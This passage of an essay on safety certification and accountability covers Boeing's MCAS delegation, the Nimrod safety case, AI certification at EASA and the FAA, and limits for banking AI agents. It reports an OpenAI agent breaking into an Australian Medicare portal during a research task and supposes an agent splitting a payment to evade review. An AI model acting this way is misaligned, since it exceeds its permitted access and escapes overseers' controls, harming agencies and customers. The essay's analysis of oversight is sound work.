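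The strongest criticism is that the FAA delegated questions of judgement as well as routine checks. A company's engineer can confirm that a bolt meets its specification almost as well as a government engineer can, because the answer is easy to check. But deciding whether an ordinary pilot will understand a confusing failure in four seconds takes judgement, and in this case one answer was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company. The 2020 law roughly follows this distinction by requiring the FAA to check assumptions about crews before it delegates critical findings.

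### The Nimrod

Britain's armed forces had an arrangement that seems better in principle. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

Between 2001 and 2005, the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence team that managed it. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "lamentable".

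BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work. QinetiQ's staff supported the case without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team had given the job to a fairly junior official without enough supervision, and later closed the remaining hazards on poor evidence. One hazard the team accepted was a fire in the part of the aircraft where the actual fire probably started.

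Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without a fatal fire (an invented figure), the true rate could still have been as high as one fatal fire in about 130,000 hours. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the inquiry thought should have been a "wake up call", according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Looking after airworthiness had become a part-time duty, and the organisation had lost technical skills.

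The inquiry criticised ten people by name, but its main remedies were changes to the system. *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, records that the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of "duty holders" (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

A duty holder is a named officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life from flying in his or her command. There are three levels, from the commander of a base or force up to the head of the service. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who can't do that must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying. Duty holders are in a much stronger position than Teal, because they command the people and aircraft involved.

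It also creates a conflict, because the officer who wants to complete a mission also decides whether the aircraft is safe enough. The separate airworthiness authority is meant to counter this. Nobody has shown how much the duty holders themselves have improved safety. Fatal military crashes are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison, and the authority, the new safety cases and the duty holders were all introduced at about the same time.

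Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. People who work with an aircraft are more likely to notice a hot pipe next to a fuel coupling than a contractor assessing it from documents. This resembles the argument for delegation, and it suggests that the people nearest the system should write the safety case and someone else should decide whether to believe it.

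### Independence, skill or protection

The two accidents point to different weaknesses. Boeing's delegated engineers had the skill, since one of them asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But they lacked a safe, mandatory channel for raising such questions with the FAA, whose staff were independent but poorly informed. QinetiQ was a separate company with no need to defend BAE's design, yet it approved work its staff had not read.

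To find out which matters most, researchers could give engineers from the FAA and from manufacturers old safety assessments with one serious flaw planted in each, such as reliance on a single sensor. Half of the manufacturers' engineers would submit their findings through their managers, and half would send them straight to the FAA with a guarantee that no manager could see who wrote them. All the engineers would also write private notes that only the researchers read. Comparing the notes with the formal findings would show which flaws engineers missed and which they noticed but did not report.

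Suppose the manufacturers' engineers noted 80% of the flaws in private but formally reported only 50% through their managers, while FAA engineers noted and reported 55%. Skill would then account for the 25 percentage points more that the manufacturers' engineers noted, and pressure for the 30 points they noted but did not report. If the protected group reported nearly 80%, the best policy would be to keep delegation and protect the engineers. If it still reported only 50%, loyalty or habit would be the more likely cause of the underreporting, and the work should go to outsiders, even less skilled ones. If all the groups noted few flaws in private, training would matter more than who employed them.

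The researchers would need about 82 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80%, if each engineer reviewed one assessment. They would need fewer if each reviewed several. The experiment would probably understate the effect of pressure, because the engineers would face nothing like the Southwest contract.

The FAA could make up for that with evidence from real programmes. It could secretly pick a random sample of delegated findings and repeat the analysis itself, focusing on judgements about severity and human behaviour. An outside body could also repeat the 2016 survey every year. If fewer than 39% of engineers perceived undue pressure and more of their warnings reached the FAA, the 2020 law would probably be working as intended. If fewer engineers perceived pressure but no more warnings reached the FAA, engineers might have stopped raising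 difficult questions.

### Certifying machine learning

Neither accident involved machine learning. MCAS followed fixed rules that an engineer could read, and the fault in the Nimrod was a hot pipe near leaking fuel.

The organisational lessons apply fairly directly to AI. Boeing rated a failure as tolerable because it assumed that someone would correct it in time. A hospital does the same if it treats a bleed missed by an AI tool as minor because it expects a radiologist to catch it. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful without repeating its failure analysis, and a hospital might similarly skip a new analysis when a vendor replaces the model in a tool it already uses.

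The software methods apply less well to neural networks. DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to lines of code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples. An image-recognition program could run nearly every line of its code to process a single photograph, so testing every line would reveal almost nothing about what the program recognises.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill this gap with "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data and the training. For a camera system that finds the runway, engineers would first define the conditions in which it may operate, such as the types of runway, weather and light. They would show that the training images cover those conditions, and keep separate images for testing. After training, they would measure how well the system performs on the test images.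 They would also check that the version installed on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they tested, and someone independent would verify the data and the training.

EASA sorts AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 assists a person, and level 2 cooperates with one. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers both levels. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 and took comments for three months, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal includes requirements for transparency, human oversight and assurance throughout a system's life, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* explains that the work responds to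 the EU AI Act.

At level 3, the person may be somewhere else or absent. EASA's draft technical guidance covers this level and also reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) still described this guidance as a proposed issue in September, when it summarised its plans for Asian and Pacific regulators.

The human-oversight rules for levels 1 and 2 will need to be tested against how pilots behave in practice, a test that Boeing's assumption about pilots failed. Students in simulated flights often followed a faulty aid even with the right answer in front of them, so EASA could require manufacturers to measure how quickly ordinary crews notice a wrong output. If a manufacturer's own staff ran those measurements, someone outside the company would need to see all the results, including those from crews who were slow to notice.

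The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap, which is a plan, not a set of certification rules. The agency plans to start with systems that stop learning before they enter service, because engineers can test a fixed version, and to address systems that keep learning in use later. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, partly to keep responsibility with the people who design and operate it.

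The FAA has begun to introduce AI of its own. Democratic lawmakers want the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the risks of a new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Because the FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, it assesses the safety of its own tool, much as Boeing's engineers do for Boeing's aircraft.

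## Who answers when AI acts faster than people can review

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a software fault within four seconds. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as advise on them, can take so many actions that this kind of assumption becomes unrealistic. An agent may start its next action before anyone has checked the last one. A firm can still name a manager who answers for the agent, but that manager can't review each action before it happens.

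### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to settle customers' disputes about card payments. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as refunding a charge, and a person needs one minute to review each. Reviewing a day's actions would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours without a break. If the agent also runs at weekends, when the reviewers are off, the bank needs 30 people. One person who tried to approve everything in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds per action.

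The bank could save time in three ways:

- **Sampling:** reviewers check a random 5% of actions.
- **Risk tiers:** reviewers check only the 500 actions a day that move more than £1,000.
- **Batch approval:** the agent groups 50 similar actions, and a reviewer spends two minutes on a summary of each group.

To compare them, suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actions are wrong, including 20 of the large ones. A large error costs £5,000 and a routine one £20. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they examine individually, but a batch summary reveals only one error in ten. (All these figures are invented.)

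| Method | Review time per day | Errors that get through | Cost of those errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 100 | £101,600 |
| Every action | 167 hours | 20 | £20,320 |
| Random 5% | 8.3 hours | 96 | £97,536 |
| Large payments only | 8.3 hours | 84 | £21,600 |
| Batches of 50 | 6.7 hours | 90 | £91,440 |

Risk tiers protect the bank almost as well as full review with a twentieth of the work, because a few large payments account for most of the potential loss. But the bank has to sort the actions correctly. If a quarter of the large payments ended up in the routine tier, the daily loss would nearly double, to £41,600. An agent that split a £10,000 payment into twenty of £500 would also avoid review.

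Sampling stops very few errors, but it shows how well the agent is working. The reviewers would normally catch about four errors a day. If a software update tripled the error rate, they would catch about 12 and probably realise that something had changed. Smaller faults take longer to find. If a new fault affected 20 customers a day, the reviewers would have a 56% chance of catching at least one case on the first day and a 91% chance by the end of the third, when it would have affected 60 customers. The bank would also need a way to reverse the actions that nobody checked.

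Batch approval works best for catching repeated errors. A reviewer who sees 50 refunds of the same £35 fee may realise that the agent has misread the bank's rules, but won't notice that one refund went to the wrong account. The reviewer is still recorded as having approved all 50 refunds, even though he or she didn't check each one.

The bank could sensibly check every large payment and a random 2% of the rest, which would take two people. But if the agent's workload grew tenfold, checking the large payments alone would take 11 people.

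### Five human roles

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) considers what happens to accountability as AI takes over more of this work. The board of Britain's FCA commissioned it to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The review describes five roles for people and assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime would work in each. Under that regime, named managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

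| Human role | Example | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI summarises the terms of a savings account on request | "Operates effectively" |
| Collaborator | AI and a person compare accounts together | "Operates effectively" |
| Consultant | AI plans a switch and asks for the person's preferences | "Operates effectively" |
| Approver | AI prepares the transfer and a person authorises it | "Increasing complexity" |
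| Observer | AI moves money within agreed limits and a person monitors the results | "Pressure point" |

When people act as consultants, the regime may already depend on them challenging the AI effectively. When they act as approvers, it is still clear who is accountable, but the process is harder to oversee. When they act as observers, Mills expects accountability to be "harder to exercise" and firms to struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The same manager may therefore be accountable in all these cases while having less and less influence over what happens.

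These assessments are forecasts based partly on 140 written submissions, not measurements of how often managers lose control. No firm that responded wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but this may be because firms prefer rules they already know.

The workload calculation suggests that the approver's role is riskier than it looks. An approver with three seconds per action relies on limits and alarms as much as an observer does, but the approval record hides this because it seems to show 10,000 considered decisions. Mills does warn that oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much work, lack information or trust the AI too readily.

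Reviewing each action may also take much longer than a minute. According to research that Mills cites, leading models in March 2024 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person four minutes, and by February 2026 they succeeded about as often on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

Mills suggests that better assurance tools, including checks before and after deployment, could help managers take reasonable steps and show that they did, even when another company supplies the model. At the bank, such a tool might report the agent's error rate every day and flag any change the supplier made. A manager who read these reports and restricted the agent when errors rose would have good evidence that they had taken reasonable steps. But reports achieve little if nobody acts on them, as happened with Knight Capital's warning emails.

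Mills also gives a reason to keep liability personal. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager whose own career is at risk would find that harder.

*FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, an analysis by Kirk, Toms and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, doubts that a firm could satisfy the regime just by asserting that a person remains involved. It advises firms to document what that person is supposed to do, when they can intervene, and how to escalate a problem. For the bank's reviewers, that record would have to include the three seconds.

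### What regulators now expect

Some regulators have begun to doubt the value of a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's decisions as it makes them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability was more important.

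The arithmetic supports their doubts, but reviewers and accountable executives have different roles. A reviewer can stop a particular payment, while an executive can decide how many reviewers to employ or whether to use the agent at all. If the bank removes the reviewer and keeps the executive, it needs another way to stop bad payments.

The FCA said it would use the Senior Managers Regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). It published more detailed expectations on 24 November 2026. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build the system or buy it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates,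 and what controls those risks require in real time and under stress. This would be difficult for a bank whose only control was a monthly sample.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so.

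Consumers can likewise approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set beforehand, according to separate FCA guidance described in Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA has said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

Limits could also shift blame onto customers. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to £500 a month, and it spends the full amount every time on insurance the customer doesn't need. The firm that sold the agent could reply that the customer agreed to the limit. That would be a poor defence if the firm knew how agents tended to use such permissions and the customer didn't. The customer would be in much the same position as a clinician who signs for software they cannot question.

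### Limits instead of approvals

If nobody can approve each action, a named person can decide in advance what the agent may do. Automatic stops enforce those limits, and the person answers for the choice of limits. Mills expects mandates to replace approval at a single moment. Firms or customers would authorise each mandate beforehand, with fixed boundaries, and could withdraw it later.

Stock markets have long used limits set in advance. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced trading halts known as circuit breakers. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall triggers another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The two shorter pauses don't apply near the end of the day. Trading halted at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020,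 as the pandemic spread. The exchanges and the SEC, which approved their rules, had decided publicly, years earlier, how far prices had to fall, so nobody had to make that decision during a panic.

A badly chosen limit can cause harm. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that investors apparently hurried to sell before the market reached the second. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, its second early close in four days, and the authorities suspended the system. The chairman of the securities regulator, Xiao Gang, lost his post the following month. But he had also been in charge during a much larger crash in 2015, so the circuit breaker may not have been the main reason.

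Trading halts depend on prices, which are easy to measure, and a 15-minute pause in trading is usually safe. An agent's limits may lack these advantages. If the bank's agent stops after taking money from one account but before paying it into another, the pause harms a customer. The agent's designers have to decide which steps it must finish or reverse before stopping.

Suppose the bank puts its head of payments, Priya Nair, in charge of the agent's limits. The agent may pay up to £1,000 per payment without approval, and no more than £20,000 an hour. A separate program stops it at either limit, and only Nair or her deputy can restart it. The agent normally makes about 400 routine payments an hour, averaging £20 each, for a total of about £8,000. A fault that raised every routine payment to £1,000 would cost nearly £400,000 an hour without the hourly limit, but the limit would stop the agent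 after it had paid out £20,000.

Nair can defend that figure without having seen any of the payments. She also has to answer for restarts. If she restarted the agent four times without finding the fault, the loss would reach £100,000.

The agent's 80 routine errors a day cost £1,600, far too little to trigger a stop under the hourly limit, so the bank would still need to sample its work to catch them.

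PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* argues that a senior manager cannot personally inspect everything that agents do, so assurance has to work at machine speed. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the workload calculation supports it. The paper recommends that one executive own the firm's standards and controls for AI, while the managers who use it remain accountable. At the bank, that executive could supply the program that stops the agent, and Nair would choose the £20,000 figure.

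### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

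| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
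| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

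Human review could not have caught this breach in time. OpenAI found it by looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reviewing just one billion runs at one minute each would take about two million working days. An automatic limit might have stopped the agent before it turned to Medicare, if a program had recognised that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency that morning.

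By 12 August, people at OpenAI knew about the incident and somebody had to tell Services Australia, so the agent's speed doesn't explain the next 29 days. Some of the delay may have gone into establishing what the agent had done, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal that every agent have a named owner would have been useful here. Although no owner could have read a billion records, a named owner could have had a duty to warn Services Australia within, say, two days of the discovery.

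OpenAI sent its warning to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. People checked this address in a "daily sweep", unlike the invented hospital's alarm mailbox, which nobody read. The email still waited almost 36 hours, and the news took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. A telephone call to the agency's head of information security would probably have prevented at least the first delay.

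If OpenAI had detected the breach on the day it happened and every later step had taken as long as it did, the prime minister's office would still have waited 38 days. Faster monitoring would have cut the delay by more than half, but removing most of the rest would have required people with clear duties and deadlines. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI laboratories publish how long they take to build and check their models. Laboratories could also publish how long they take to notify the victims of incidents.

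### Real control or just a name

Someone accountable for an agent's limits has real control if they can change the limits, know how much harm the limits allow, and have seen the automatic stop work. Nair would have that control if she could cut the hourly limit from £20,000 to £5,000 this afternoon without asking the head of sales. If she had inherited the £20,000 limit from a supplier's default settings and had never seen the stop work, the bank would be holding her accountable for actions she didn't control.

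What she should have to explain depends on what went wrong. If the agent wrongly pays out £20,000 and stops, she should explain why she considered that loss acceptable, but nobody could fairly blame her for missing a particular payment. If it pays out £3 million because the stop failed, she should explain why nobody had tested the stop. If the agent instead emails customers' bank statements to strangers, neither limit applies because no money moves. She would be at fault only if a competent manager would have foreseen the danger and restricted the agent's access to the statements.

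That last case shows the main weakness of limits, which is that people can set them only for harms they have thought of. OpenAI's agent was supposed to research medical spending, and a cap on its budget would not have kept it out of the portal. A list of the systems an agent may enter covers more unexpected cases than a list of forbidden actions, but it also makes the agent less useful.

Limits can also loosen over time. JPMorgan responded to a breach of its risk limit in 2012 by temporarily raising the limit, and Nair's colleagues may ask her to do the same whenever a stop annoys customers. If the bank runs 50 agents with the same hourly limit, it could also lose £1 million in an hour without any of them exceeding it. Someone outside Nair's department should therefore review every change to the limits, every restart and the total the agents could lose together.

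Some harms are beyond the control of any one firm. Mills warns that firms relying on the same models may behave in similar ways, and that problems could then spread quickly between them. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank each allow an AI agent to move up to £5,000 of their savings. The agents all read the same alarming report about the bank and withdraw the full amount. The bank loses £1 billion in deposits, although every agent stayed within the limit its customer had agreed to.

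An exchange can halt trading in a falling market because it sees all the trades on its system, but no bank can see what other banks' customers are doing. Mills therefore wants the FCA to build AI tools that continuously monitor the whole financial system, while human supervisors decide when to intervene. According to LawFuel, an FCA speech in October described the regulator as becoming an "agentic regulator". If withdrawals like these took only minutes, the supervisors would be too slow to decide case by case, so the FCA would have to set its own limits beforehand and have a named official answer for them.
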